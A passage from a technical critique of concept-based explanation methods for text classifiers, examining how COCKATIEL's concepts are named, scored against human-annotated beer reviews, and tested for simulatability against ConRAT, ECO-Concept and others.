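The published formula attributes a little acting to a word that carries only music, because the two directions share the third number.

If the concepts rebuild both activations exactly, we can work out how much spills over:

φ(*k*) alone = φ(*k*) together + Σ φ(*l*) together × (*w*ₖ · *w*ₗ) / (*w*ₖ · *w*ₖ)

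The sum covers every other concept *l*. For acting it gives 0 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. NMF directions contain no negative numbers, so their overlap can't be negative. Spillover alone therefore never makes a word that strengthens one concept appear to weaken another. With 20 concepts, small amounts of spillover from several concepts can add up. Fitting all the concepts jointly avoids this spillover and requires no extra runs of the transformer.

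Jourdan and colleagues colour each word by the concept for which its φ is highest, with darker shades for higher values. But the colours depend on the arbitrary scale of the concept directions. For example, a word with a φ of 0.3 for acting and 0.5 for music gets the colour for music. If we halve the length of the acting direction, φ for acting rises to 0.6 and the word gets the colour for acting instead. Multiplying each φ by the length of its concept direction would prevent this, but the published formula doesn't include that step.

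Removing one element at a time can also miss words that duplicate each other. In "a superb, magnificent performance", either adjective may be enough to keep the acting coefficient high, so each appears unimportant.

### Words or clauses

Removing whole clauses solves that problem if both words are in the same clause. It also helps with negation. In "there isn't a dull moment", the word "dull" may contribute to a concept of praise, but a reader who sees only "dull" highlighted for that concept will suspect a mistake, whereas the whole clause makes sense as praise.

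However, a clause can contain two ideas, so highlighting all of "the leads are superb in a dreary film" doesn't show which half matters. Jourdan and colleagues illustrate the trade-off by marking the same sentences for the same concepts by word and by clause, using a software tagger to find the clauses. They recommend trying different combinations for each use, and warn against occluding clauses when the concepts come from single words. A reasonable compromise is to start with clauses and then remove single words from the clause with the highest φ.

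### The names for the film concepts

Jourdan and colleagues chose names for their film concepts by hand, after looking at the words and clauses that occlusion had marked. They named the three most influential of the 20 concepts for each class:

| Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|
| "the favorite movie" | "the worst movie" |
| "technically good/interesting movie" | "middling movie" |
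| "good comedy or family movie" | "boring/stupid movie" |

They find these ideas natural, and most people would probably agree. But some names add more information to the label than others. "Good comedy or family movie" describes the film, and "middling movie" suggests that the classifier distinguishes lukewarm reviews from angry ones. "The worst movie" nearly restates the negative class. If the concept stands for nothing more, we have learned only that the model labels very negative reviews as negative.

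The LSTM's single dominant concept for each class is just positive or negative language. Jourdan and colleagues say the LSTM's explanations are poor because the model is poor. The smaller number of concepts they asked for may also be a cause, as may the LSTM's vocabulary, which has only 1,001 entries in their published code. A network that can't tell most of the rarer words apart has little to build specific concepts from, whatever its architecture. If the LSTM does little more than weigh positive words against negative ones, "positive language" is a good explanation of it.

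Because the names depend on who chooses them, Jourdan and colleagues suggest making naming more objective with topic modelling, which finds common themes in texts automatically. A simpler check is to have two people name the concepts separately, then have a third match each name to excerpts that neither of them used. If the third person can't match them, the names are too vague or too personal.

### A list of words instead of a name

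An analyst can also skip the name and show the evidence. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, list the options: word clouds, examples with highlighted words, labels from human annotators, the best match from a bank of labels, and labels written by a language model. They compared two of them:

- For the word list, they ran frequent words through the classifier and kept the five that activated each concept most strongly. If a concept could have negative coefficients, they added the five words at the other end, which guards against naming only half of a contrast such as "acting rather than music".
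- For the written labels, they asked OpenAI's o1 model for possible concepts with example sentences, ran the sentences through the classifier, and gave each concept the label whose sentences activated it most.

A second language model then used the explanations to predict the classifier's labels. Its predictions were better with the word lists than with o1's names in most cases. On IMDB, o1's names ranked below giving no explanation. This is a weak test of written names, however, because o1 saw no excerpts from the concepts and could only guess what a film-review classifier might have learned.

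Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, compared concept names generated by a language model with word lists, and the word lists scored significantly higher in five of six types of prompt. They also advise caution with such scores, because when the class names are visible, the predicting model can often do well by classifying the texts itself, and the explanations change its answers little. In one test where the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described its concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods got the same average score, 0.712.

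Hiding the class names creates a different problem. A deliberately empty explanation that gave each class's real name as its concept got the highest score, because it revealed which hidden class was which. A concept name like "the worst movie" could likewise score very well while telling us little, because it mostly restates the class.

Word lists are easy to produce, and language models can use them at least as well as written names. People may differ, because five isolated words leave more to the reader's imagination than a phrase does. In ConSim, Poché and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that people would produce the same ranking as language models. They also regard interpretation as the bottleneck of concept-based methods.

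### Language models as namers

Naming thousands of sparse autoencoder features by hand is impractical, so researchers usually give a large language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask it for a short description. Feldhus and Kopf trace this approach to OpenAI researchers who used GPT-4 in 2023 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Descriptions produced this way vary with the prompt and the model that writes them, and they are often too broad.

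The OpenAI researchers scored each description by simulation. A language model reads the description and a new text and predicts how strongly each token will activate the neuron. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or higher. Not all of the low scores are due to GPT-4's descriptions, because neurons often respond to unrelated things and many can't be summed up in one phrase. We expect concepts to score higher because they are supposed to be easier to describe.

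Another approach is to test whether the name picks out the right texts. For example, a concept might have high coefficients in the first two of these invented sentences and low ones in the others.

| Sentence | Concept | "Praise" | "Praise of the two leads" | "Praise of the acting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The leads are superb." | High | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| "The villain steals every scene." | High | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
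| "What a gorgeous score." | Low | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| "I checked my watch twice." | Low | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

"Praise" covers both of the concept's sentences but also one that doesn't belong. "Praise of the two leads" covers no wrong sentences but leaves out the one about the villain. Only "praise of the acting" sorts all four sentences correctly. If we had tested the names on the two high-scoring sentences alone, "praise" would have looked just as good as "praise of the acting", so the test has to include sentences in which the concept is weak. For a sentiment classifier, these should include other sentences from the same class, because even a name as broad as "praise" will easily separate positive sentences from negative ones.

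Feldhus and Kopf consider the most rigorous tests of a concept's name to be those that measure the concept's effect on the output. An evaluator artificially strengthens the concept and checks whether the output changes as expected from the name. This works well for a model that generates text, where strengthening a concept named "legal terms" should make legal terms more likely. A sentiment classifier has only two outputs, so the test can show that a concept named "good acting" pushes reviews towards positive, but it can't distinguish that name from "good music", which would also pass.

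If the correct name for a concept is already known, an evaluator can measure how similar the proposed name is to it in meaning. People can also judge whether a name fits the examples, but this is slow and expensive.

Li and colleagues included the automatic simulation score in their reliability tests and found that it changed too much when they repeated the measurement on the same concepts. It also cost about a dollar per concept. As a cheaper substitute, they collected the words that most strongly activated a concept, along with influential words from their context. They then used an embedding model, which turns words into lists of numbers, to measure how similar these words were in meaning.

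Three people rated the same concepts for readability. The word-similarity score agreed with their ratings about as well as the simulation score did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.56 compared with 0.54. The raters agreed with each other more closely, at 0.77 on average, so neither score can replace them. Word similarity is useful for sorting a long list of concepts, but it favours topics with their own vocabulary. A concept that responds to sarcasm might be clear to readers and still score badly, because sarcastic sentences needn't share any words.

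### How many of COCKATIEL's concepts have a clear meaning?

The six film concepts in the COCKATIEL paper all have names, but they are the most influential ones, and the method's developers chose the names. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined all 20 concepts. They gave a language model the five most representative examples of each concept and asked it to summarize, in no more than ten words, how the strongly activated parts were related, or to answer "No relation found".

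The ECO-Concept paper compares its method with COCKATIEL on three measures. Meaning is the share of concepts for which a language model found a relation. Distinctness is the share that the model labeled unique. Consistency measures how well a concept's ten strongest words fit together as a topic.

| Reviews | Method | Meaning | Distinctness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (IMDB) | COCKATIEL | 35% | 40% | 0.41 |
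| Films (IMDB) | ECO-Concept | 65% | 65% | 0.52 |
| Beer | COCKATIEL | 55% | 60% | 0.42 |
| Beer | ECO-Concept | 85% | 75% | 0.49 |

The language model found a meaning for 7 of COCKATIEL's 20 film concepts and 11 of its 20 beer concepts. ECO-Concept had a higher share of meaningful concepts on all seven datasets, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. COCKATIEL was slightly more consistent on hotel reviews, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its use of shorter sentences.

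COCKATIEL has more unique film concepts than meaningful ones, probably because the distinctness score counted "No relation found" as one unique answer. This would also explain why distinctness exceeds meaning by at most one concept in 20 in all 28 combinations of method and dataset. If that is right, COCKATIEL's meaningful film and beer concepts were all different from one another, and its distinctness scores were low only because many of its concepts had no clear meaning. ECO-Concept had some duplicates among its beer concepts.

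Sun and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, ECO-Concept, and the test suits ECO-Concept particularly well. ECO-Concept is a new classifier that learns its concepts along with the task. During training, one language model names each concept, and another marks the words in new examples that fit the name. The training then moves the concept's activations closer to those marks. This rewards concepts that a language model can summarize, which is very nearly what the meaning score measures. The summaries for ECO-Concept also seem to have used ten examples per concept instead of five.

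This doesn't explain the whole difference. Sun and colleagues also report scores that appear to come from ECO-Concept before the language models' feedback, 60% for meaning on films and 70% on beer. It already had most of its lead over COCKATIEL on films at that stage. But ECO-Concept can't explain a classifier that someone already uses.

The 35% is also based on one language model's judgments of five examples per concept, and it could be too high or too low. The model may miss relations that people would notice. In a test by Sun and colleagues, people picked out the example that didn't belong 83% of the time for COCKATIEL's film concepts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The model may also find meaningless relations, because "praise for the film" accurately summarizes almost any five positive reviews. Mixing in sets of randomly chosen reviews from the same class would show how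 often that happens.

People tended to agree with the names, rating them 4.56 out of 5 on average for films and 4.21 for beer. But they rated only ECO-Concept's names, and they saw each name beside three of the concept's strongest examples, which even an overly broad name will fit.

The meaning score counts all 20 concepts equally, so some of those without a name may matter little to the classifier. But influential concepts can also lack a name. Sun and colleagues give the example of a beer review whose writer complains of a "sickeningly sweet" taste and warns others to avoid the beer. COCKATIEL's top three concepts for the review were "Positive sentiment phrases", "Sweet and malty flavors" and one with no relation found. For a concept like the last, it is better to publish the excerpts without a name than to invent one that readers will take for a finding.

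## Measuring agreement with human annotations: the beer-review test

If someone has marked which parts of a text discuss which subject, an analyst can test a concept without naming it, by measuring how closely it matches the marks. Jourdan and colleagues did this with beer reviews, comparing COCKATIEL with models that select passages as part of making a prediction.

### The annotated reviews

The reviews come from BeerAdvocate, a website where people rate a beer's look, smell, feel and taste (called appearance, aroma, palate and taste in later papers), add an overall rating, and write a short text. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) collected nearly 1.6 million of these reviews for *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. They wanted a program to identify which aspect each sentence discusses, and needed correct labels to test it.

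The researchers first tried to get labels from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers labelled 9,245 sentences from 1,000 reviews but agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 30% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.11 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then hired two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. Both labelled the same 1,000 reviews independently, and their kappa was 0.93. Later studies use 994 annotated reviews from this collection.

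With labels this consistent, a low score is unlikely to be the annotators' fault. But the labels record what a sentence is about, not whether it gives a reason for the rating. "Pours dark brown with a tan head" is labeled as appearance even though it doesn't show whether the reviewer approves.

The ratings for different aspects are also correlated, with an average correlation of 0.64 and a maximum of 0.79 (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*). Someone who likes the taste usually likes the smell too, so a classifier can predict the overall rating well without distinguishing the two.

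### From a concept to marked text

Jourdan and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict whether a review's overall rating was above 3. They did not give the model the ratings for individual aspects or the sentence labels. They then ran NMF with 10 and with 20 concepts and looked for the concept that best located each aspect in the 994 annotated reviews.

A concept coefficient is a number for a whole excerpt, but the comparison requires a yes or no for each piece of text. The obvious solution is to compute a coefficient for each sentence and mark the whole sentence if its coefficient is above a cut-off. Jourdan and colleagues don't state their rule for this test, but a figure caption attributes the marks to the NMF step, which suggests that they marked whole sentences and did not use occlusion to pick out words.

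Beer reviews can be hard to split into sentences. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) notes that many reviewers start each part with a header such as "appearance:" or "a:". One review reproduced in *FR* (2022) has headers for appearance, smell, taste and mouthfeel but no full stops between these parts. A program that ends a sentence only at a full stop would treat them all as one excerpt, so no concept could cover the smell without also covering the taste.

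### Precision, recall and F1

Once we have two sets of marked words, one from the concept and one from the annotators, we can count the words that are in both. Precision is the share of the concept's words that the annotators also marked. Recall is the share of the annotators' words that the concept also marked. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This simplifies to a form that is easier to work with:

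F1 = 2 × overlap / (words marked by the concept + words marked by the annotators)

Here is an invented review of 42 words: "Pours a cloudy gold with a thin head. Smells of oranges and wet grass. It tastes of oranges too, sour at first and then much sweeter. The body is thin and a little flat. Still, I would happily order another one tomorrow." The annotators have marked the six-word second sentence as aroma. The table gives the scores for three possible predictions of which words describe the aroma. F1 is multiplied by 100, as in the published results.

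| Words marked as aroma | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "oranges and wet" (3 words) | 3/3 = 100% | 3/6 = 50% | 67 |
| The smell and taste sentences (18 words) | 6/18 = 33% | 6/6 = 100% | 50 |
| The whole review (42 words) | 6/42 = 14% | 6/6 = 100% | 25 |

The first prediction contains no mistakes, but it loses half its recall because the annotators marked the whole sentence. The last prediction does not help locate the text about aroma, yet it still scores 25.

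### Models that select their own reasons

The models in the comparison are rationale models, which choose part of the text and base the prediction on that part alone, rather than explaining an already trained classifier.

Lei and colleagues introduced the design that later papers call RNP. It has two networks, a generator that selects words and an encoder that predicts the rating from the selected words. They learn together, without any human marks, by minimizing

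(prediction error)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The second term keeps the selection short. The third favours phrases over scattered words.

RNP did very well in its original test. Its precision, the share of selected words that were in sentences with the right label, was 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. It selected 14% of the text for appearance and 7% for each of the other two. Lei and colleagues note that their model selects words while the annotations cover whole sentences, and they report precision and the percentage selected instead of F1.

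Three of the other baselines extend this design. RNP-3P adds a third network that is trained to predict the rating from the words the generator leaves out, which pushes the generator to select all the useful words. Intro-3P also gives the generator a separate model's prediction based on the whole review. InvRAT is designed to exclude words that are only accidentally correlated with the rating.

All four select one passage per review. To find four aspects, researchers have to train four models, each on the ratings for one aspect.

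### ConRAT

Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, removed this limitation with ConRAT, which learns several concepts at once from the overall rating. It works in three steps:

1. A generator chooses a starting point in the review for each concept and marks the next ℓ words. The researchers fix ℓ in advance, and it is the same for every concept.
2. A selector decides whether each concept is really present. If a review never mentions the smell, for example, the model can ignore that passage.
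3. A predictor turns each remaining passage into class scores and adds them up, using a learned weight for each concept.

ConRAT uses two penalties to keep its concepts distinct, one for overlapping passages and one for different passages that the model represents in similar ways. It also learns to imitate a teacher, an ordinary network that reads the whole review.

For the beer reviews, Antognini and Faltings trained ten concepts, kept the five whose passages overlapped least, and matched these by hand to the four aspects and a fifth label for the overall impression. With 20-word passages, ConRAT's F1 averaged 44.9 over all five, compared with 34.8 for InvRAT, the best baseline. With 10-word passages, the scores were 28.0 and 25.5.

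They also showed people the marked passages without the rest of the review and asked them to guess both the aspect and whether the opinion was positive. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. People did best with ConRAT's passages and second best with InvRAT's. Aroma and palate caused the most errors for every model, possibly because people confuse them with taste.

Passages that overlapped more with the annotations were not always more informative. With 10-word passages, ConRAT correctly predicted whether the appearance rating was positive for 92% of the reviews, although it had never trained on that rating. With 20-word passages, F1 for appearance rose from 34.8 to 55.3, but its accuracy in predicting the rating fell to 68%.

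RNP scored far lower in this comparison than in the original test. With 20-word passages, its precision on appearance was 30.8%, compared with 96.3% originally. Here RNP had to select a single passage of fixed length. Antognini and Faltings also sampled from all the reviews, while earlier studies used subsets in which the aspect ratings were less correlated. They describe their setting as harder but closer to real data, and suspect that the correlations misled the baselines. A method that beats RNP here has therefore not beaten RNP's best known result.

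### COCKATIEL's scores

Jourdan and colleagues took the baseline scores from the ConRAT paper and added their own. The table shows COCKATIEL and the two strongest baselines. The averages cover appearance, aroma, palate and taste.

| Method | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 | Appearance F1 | Aroma F1 | Palate F1 | Taste F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvRAT, ℓ = 20 | 37.5 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 49.6 | 26.9 | 24.1 | 34.5 |
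| ConRAT, ℓ = 20 | 43.8 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 55.3 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 42.4 |
| COCKATIEL, ℓ = 20 | 40.6 | 58.4 | 47.0 | 69.4 | 37.7 | 32.4 | 48.4 |
| InvRAT, ℓ = 10 | 36.6 | 15.7 | 21.8 | 36.3 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 17.9 |
| ConRAT, ℓ = 10 | 38.2 | 17.6 | 23.8 | 34.8 | 22.7 | 17.3 | 20.3 |
| COCKATIEL, ℓ = 10 | 39.5 | 58.4 | 45.5 | 59.7 | 38.9 | 32.5 | 50.9 |

COCKATIEL has the highest average F1 in both halves of the table, by 6 points in the first and almost 22 in the second. It is strongest on appearance, and it is level with ConRAT on palate with ℓ = 20.

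COCKATIEL approaches these scores even though its classifier learned only whether people liked the beer overall, while InvRAT learned from the ratings for each aspect. The classifier's activations still contain information that separates sentences about appearance from the rest.

But the paper goes further and concludes that COCKATIEL matches the human annotations better than all the other methods on precision, recall and F1, a claim Jourdan repeats in her thesis. The table contradicts this for precision, where ConRAT with ℓ = 20 averages 43.8% and COCKATIEL averages 40.6%. The difference is largest for taste, at 56.5% for ConRAT and 36.1% for COCKATIEL. COCKATIEL's advantage in F1 comes from recall, which depends heavily on how much text a method marks.

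### Two meanings of ℓ

In this table, ℓ is the length of a passage in words for ConRAT and the other baselines, but the number of concepts for COCKATIEL. The table therefore puts COCKATIEL with 10 concepts beside ConRAT with 10-word passages, although the two settings are unrelated.

This matters because a short passage can't get a high F1 when the annotation is long. Suppose the annotators marked 30 words and a model may mark only 10. Even if all 10 are correct, recall is a third and F1 is 2 × 10 / (10 + 30), or 50 on the table's scale. In general, for a passage of ℓ words and an annotation of *L* words,

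F1 ≤ 2 × min(ℓ, *L*) / (ℓ + *L*)

A method that marks whole sentences has no such limit, because the annotations consist of whole sentences.

To see how much this cost ConRAT, we need to know how long the annotations are. Neither paper gives their length, but we can work it out from the scores. Precision times the number of marked words gives the overlap, and so does recall times the number of annotated words. Therefore

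annotated words = marked words × precision / recall

InvRAT always marks exactly ℓ words, so we can estimate the average annotation length from its precision and recall. For taste, its 20-word passages have a precision of 46.6% and a recall of 27.4%, so the average annotation has about 20 × 46.6 / 27.4 = 34 words. Its 10-word passages also give 34. The calculation assumes that the researchers pooled all the reviews before computing the scores. The table shows the estimates for all four aspects and the limits that follow from them.

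| Aspect | Annotated words per review | Highest possible F1, 10-word passages | Highest possible F1, 20-word passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 24 | 59 | 91 |
| Aroma | 19 | 69 | 97 |
| Palate | 17 | 73 | 93 |
| Taste | 34 | 45 | 74 |
| Average | | 62 | 89 |

The true limits are somewhat lower, because annotations vary in length and may be spread over several parts of a review.

COCKATIEL's F1 for taste with 10 concepts was 50.9. No method restricted to 10-word passages could have reached that, even one that never marked a wrong word. The gap of almost 22 points in the second half of the table is therefore largely due to passage length, and we shouldn't use it to compare the methods. The gap of 6 points in the first half is more informative, though 20-word passages still put ConRAT at a disadvantage on taste.

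ConRAT's own scores show the effect too. When passage length increased from 10 to 20 words, average F1 rose from 23.8 to 40.9 and average precision from 38.2% to 43.8%. COCKATIEL's F1 hardly changed between 10 and 20 concepts, and there's no reason to expect a similar jump, since having more concepts doesn't mean each one marks more text.

### What marking everything would score

The opposite strategy is to mark the whole review for every aspect. Recall is then 100%, and precision equals the share of the text that the aspect covers. If that share is *p*,

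F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

We can estimate *p* by dividing the number of annotated words by the length of a review. Antognini and Faltings report an average length of 184 words for their sample, and Lei and colleagues report 145 for the full collection. The table uses both lengths, so it gives a range for *p*.

| Aspect | Share of the text | F1 of marking everything | COCKATIEL's F1, 20 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
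| Appearance | 13–17% | 23–28 | 69.4 |
| Aroma | 10–13% | 19–23 | 37.7 |
| Palate | 9–12% | 17–21 | 32.4 |
| Taste | 18–23% | 31–38 | 48.4 |
| Average | | 23–28 | 47.0 |

COCKATIEL clearly does better than this on appearance. On taste its lead is only 10 to 17 points.

Marking every word would also get about the same F1 as ConRAT with 10-word passages, or slightly higher. That is a reason to distrust F1 here. ConRAT's short passages for appearance have a precision of 51.7%, at least three times what we would get by marking words at random, so they do help the reader find where the review discusses appearance. Their F1 is still low because they are short, which limits recall.

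By the same arithmetic, COCKATIEL with 20 concepts marked roughly 25 words per review for appearance, 23 for aroma, 33 for palate and 69 for taste. The concept that best matched taste therefore covered more than a third of the average review, about twice as much text as the annotators marked and more than three times ConRAT's 20 words. This explains how it could have a recall of 73.3% with a precision of only 36.1%.

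It also means that the beer test can't have used COCKATIEL's usual cut-off, the highest 10% of a concept's coefficients, at least not on the annotated reviews. A tenth of the sentences would hardly contain more than a third of the words. The cut-off must have been looser or based on other text. Anyone who repeats the test needs to know which, because moving the cut-off trades precision for recall.

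### Picking the concepts with the answers in view

For each aspect, Jourdan and colleagues searched the whole annotated set for the concept with the highest F1 and reported that F1. They used the same reviews to choose the concepts and to score them, which usually makes a result look better than it is.

Luck probably contributed little. Random differences mostly even out over the set's 9,000 or so annotated sentences, so if 20 concepts marked sentences completely at random, the best would beat the average by only a point or two. That wouldn't be enough to explain a 6-point lead over ConRAT, let alone an F1 of 69.4 on appearance.

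The bigger problem is that the search shows only that at least one of 20 concepts matches an aspect, and a reader could easily conclude that COCKATIEL's concepts in general match the way people think about beer. At most four of the 20 entered the results, and we don't know how well the others matched anything. When Sun and colleagues used a language model to interpret COCKATIEL's 20 beer concepts, it found a meaning for only 11.

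The search could also pick the same concept for more than one aspect. Reviewers use words like "caramel" and "hops" for both smell and taste, so a single concept for these flavours could score highest for both. We can't tell from the published scores whether this happened.

ConRAT allowed less freedom in choosing concepts. It reduced ten concepts to five by measuring overlap between passages on a separate set of reviews, without using the annotations, and then had to match those five to the five labels by hand. Hand matching isn't ideal either, since another person might have matched them differently. But a useless concept among the five would have lowered the average, while COCKATIEL's search left out useless concepts.

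Nor did the search consider influence. Jourdan and colleagues describe the test as only an automatic check that the method can produce understandable concepts.

### Other differences

The COCKATIEL and ConRAT classifiers solved slightly different problems, so their accuracies (95.2% and 91.4%) aren't directly comparable, although the published table lists them in the same column. For ConRAT, Antognini and Faltings counted ratings of 3 and above as positive, left out reviews rated between 2 and 3, and sampled equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. COCKATIEL's classifier had to predict whether the rating was above 3, so a beer rated exactly 3 was positive for ConRAT and negative for COCKATIEL.

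The networks differ even more. COCKATIEL explained RoBERTa, which was pretrained on a huge amount of text before being trained on beer reviews. ConRAT used a GRU, a smaller recurrent network whose only pretrained part was its word vectors, with 100 numbers for each word.

An example in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) suggests that the choice of classifier could matter. The researchers trained a BERT classifier and a GRU classifier on appearance ratings, then tested them on other aspects. In one review, the writer liked the beer's appearance but not its aroma or palate. BERT got all three right, while the GRU predicted positive for all of them. This is only one review, but if transformers do distinguish the aspects better, part of COCKATIEL's lead may come from RoBERTa rather than NMF.

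The COCKATIEL paper leaves out the overall impression, which was ConRAT's best category with an F1 of 60.7. The averages for ConRAT and COCKATIEL both cover the same four remaining aspects, so they are comparable. RNP's average of 24.9 in the ℓ = 20 rows is an error because it still includes the fifth category, and the correct four-aspect figure is 22.3. With the fifth category included, ConRAT's average is 44.9, and COCKATIEL would need an F1 of at least about 36 on overall impressions to keep the higher average. It might well score that high, since its classifier learned from the overall rating, but the paper doesn't report the score.

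### A fairer test

Most of these problems are easy to fix, because the annotated reviews already exist and COCKATIEL is quick to rerun. A better comparison could go like this:

1. Use the same rating cut-offs and the same reviews for every method, and build ConRAT on RoBERTa instead of a GRU. Any remaining difference is then more likely to come from the way the methods find concepts.
2. Divide the 994 reviews at random into two halves of 497. Use the first half to choose a concept and a cut-off for each aspect, and the second half only for scoring. Then swap the halves, repeat the procedure with other random divisions, and report how much the scores vary. Choose ConRAT's concepts in the same way.
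3. Make the units equal. One option is to extend each ConRAT passage to the complete sentences it touches. Another is to use occlusion to reduce COCKATIEL's sentences to passages of ℓ words.
4. Compare the methods with simple alternatives, including random concepts.
5. Publish the influence of each concept beside its F1.

The third step should also equalize the amount of marked text. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) did this on the beer reviews by tuning its models to select a similar percentage of words. If two methods mark the same number of words, precision, recall and F1 will all rank them the same way, because each measure then depends only on the overlap with the human annotations. Repeating the comparison at 10%, 20% and 30% of the text would show whether one method is better for short passages and another for long ones.

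For the fourth step, useful comparisons include marking the whole review, which gives a minimum score that any useful method should beat. Another is a rule that looks for headers, like the one *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* used to cut out the text between "appearance:" or "a:" and the next header. Its score would show how much of the task is easy. If a concept scores no higher than this rule on reviews with headers, it may capture little more than the headers.

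Random concepts would be a useful control here, as in the deletion test. The analyst would search 20 random non-negative directions for the best match to each aspect, just as with the NMF directions. These concepts would still use RoBERTa's activations, which may separate appearance from taste so clearly that even a random direction captures some of the difference. If they scored nearly as high as COCKATIEL's concepts, NMF would explain little of the agreement with the human annotations.

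RoBERTa with the same head but no training on beer reviews would be another good control. Pre-training alone probably teaches a model that "amber" and "foam" belong together. If this model's concepts matched the annotations as well as the trained classifier's did, the agreement would reflect general knowledge of language and wouldn't be evidence of how the classifier classifies beer reviews.

At the other end of the scale, one human expert's labels could be scored against the other's to give readers an idea of what a good score is. The experts' kappa is 0.93, so their F1 should be very high.

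The last step requires no new method, since COCKATIEL already computes the total Sobol index of every concept. The results could go in a table with one row per concept, listing its F1 for each aspect, its Sobol index, and whether it raises or lowers the score. *EDUCE* (2019) published part of such a table for the same 994 reviews, with each concept's precision for each aspect (one concept reached 97% on appearance) and the total percentage of words selected.

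Suppose the concept for appearance had an F1 of 69 and an index of 0.01. RoBERTa's activations would then contain information about whether a sentence discusses appearance, but the concept would have almost no effect on the predicted rating. If the index were 0.4, the same F1 would be much better evidence that the classifier predicts ratings partly from what reviewers write about a beer's appearance.

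## Testing whether explanations help anyone predict the model

Jourdan and colleagues gave no reason for leaving simulatability to later work, but cost is a likely one. A deletion test can be run with only a computer, but a simulatability test requires people to study a classifier's outputs and then predict new ones, preferably with a separate group for each method. Jourdan and her co-author Picard later helped develop a simulatability test that uses a language model instead of people.

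### How to run the test with people

Such a test can go wrong in two ways. People may read the answer off the explanation, or they may judge the text themselves and get the same answer as the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a procedure to prevent both:

1. People study 16 texts with the correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new texts.
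3. They study the original 16 texts again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the texts from step 2 again.

The gain between steps 2 and 4 measures how much the explanations help. The test texts never come with explanations, because many explanations reveal the output. For example, LIME, which fits a simple weighted formula to the model's behaviour around one text, gives the predicted probability. The model is wrong on half of the test texts, so someone who always gives the correct label scores only 50%. People also have to answer every question, so a method can't score well by covering only a few easy cases.

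People in Hase and Bansal's test see the same examples twice and answer the same questions twice, so practice could account for part of any gain that Hase and Bansal attribute to the explanations. A control group that studied the examples twice without explanations would show how much of the gain comes from practice.

One study tested five explanation methods with 32 students, using a neural network that classified excerpts from film reviews and another that classified table data. Some of the questions used counterfactual simulation, in which people see a text, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of the text. On the film reviews, the students were right 63% of the time before they saw explanations. Afterwards, their accuracy changed by between -1.9 and +3.8 percentage points, depending on the method, but the margins of error were about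 10 points or more, so none of the methods clearly helped.

The result also does not show that the explanations were useless. Reducing the margin from 10 points to 3 would take about 11 times as many answers, or more than 2,000 per method. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) used a similar procedure with 20 examples and found that participants differed greatly from one another, both before and after they saw explanations.

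The procedure may also be too hard. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) points out that people in the forward test had explanations only during training. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some told Hase and Bansal that they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 7, which is much easier than testing people's predictions, but found no evidence that the ratings predicted whether people would answer correctly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

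### Finding the odd one out

None of those five methods finds concepts. Sun and colleagues did test concepts with people. They compared their own classifier, ECO-Concept, with COCKATIEL, ConceptSHAP, and ProtoTEx, a classifier that explains its outputs with groups of similar training examples.

They began with an intruder test, like the one for CRAFT's image crops. Participants saw four texts with highlighted passages and had to find the odd one out. The 42 participants came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and also rated the concepts in a separate survey. The test covered all 20 concepts of each method, and three people answered each question, so every percentage in the table is based on 60 answers.

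| Reviews | Guessing | ConceptSHAP | ProtoTEx | COCKATIEL | ECO-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (IMDB) | 25% | 63.3% | 68.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Beer | 25% | 48.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 75.0% |

On the film dataset, COCKATIEL scored 50 right answers and ECO-Concept scored 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But ECO-Concept also came first on the other five datasets, so its concepts are probably somewhat more coherent.

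COCKATIEL's film score is surprisingly high, given that a language model found a meaning for only 7 of the same 20 concepts. If people had recognized the intruder for those 7 and guessed for the other 13, they would have been right only about 51% of the time. The examples of most concepts must therefore have had something in common that people could see.

That something may just have been sentiment. COCKATIEL finds concepts separately for each class. If Sun and colleagues kept that design and picked intruders at random from the other concepts, about half of the intruders came from the opposite class, and people could spot those by sentiment alone, as with a complaint among three compliments. Someone who recognized only sentiment would get that half right and guess a quarter of the rest correctly, scoring 62.5%. COCKATIEL's beer score was 63.3%. Taking every intruder from the same class as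 the other three examples would show whether people can see anything more specific.

### Predicting the classifier's label

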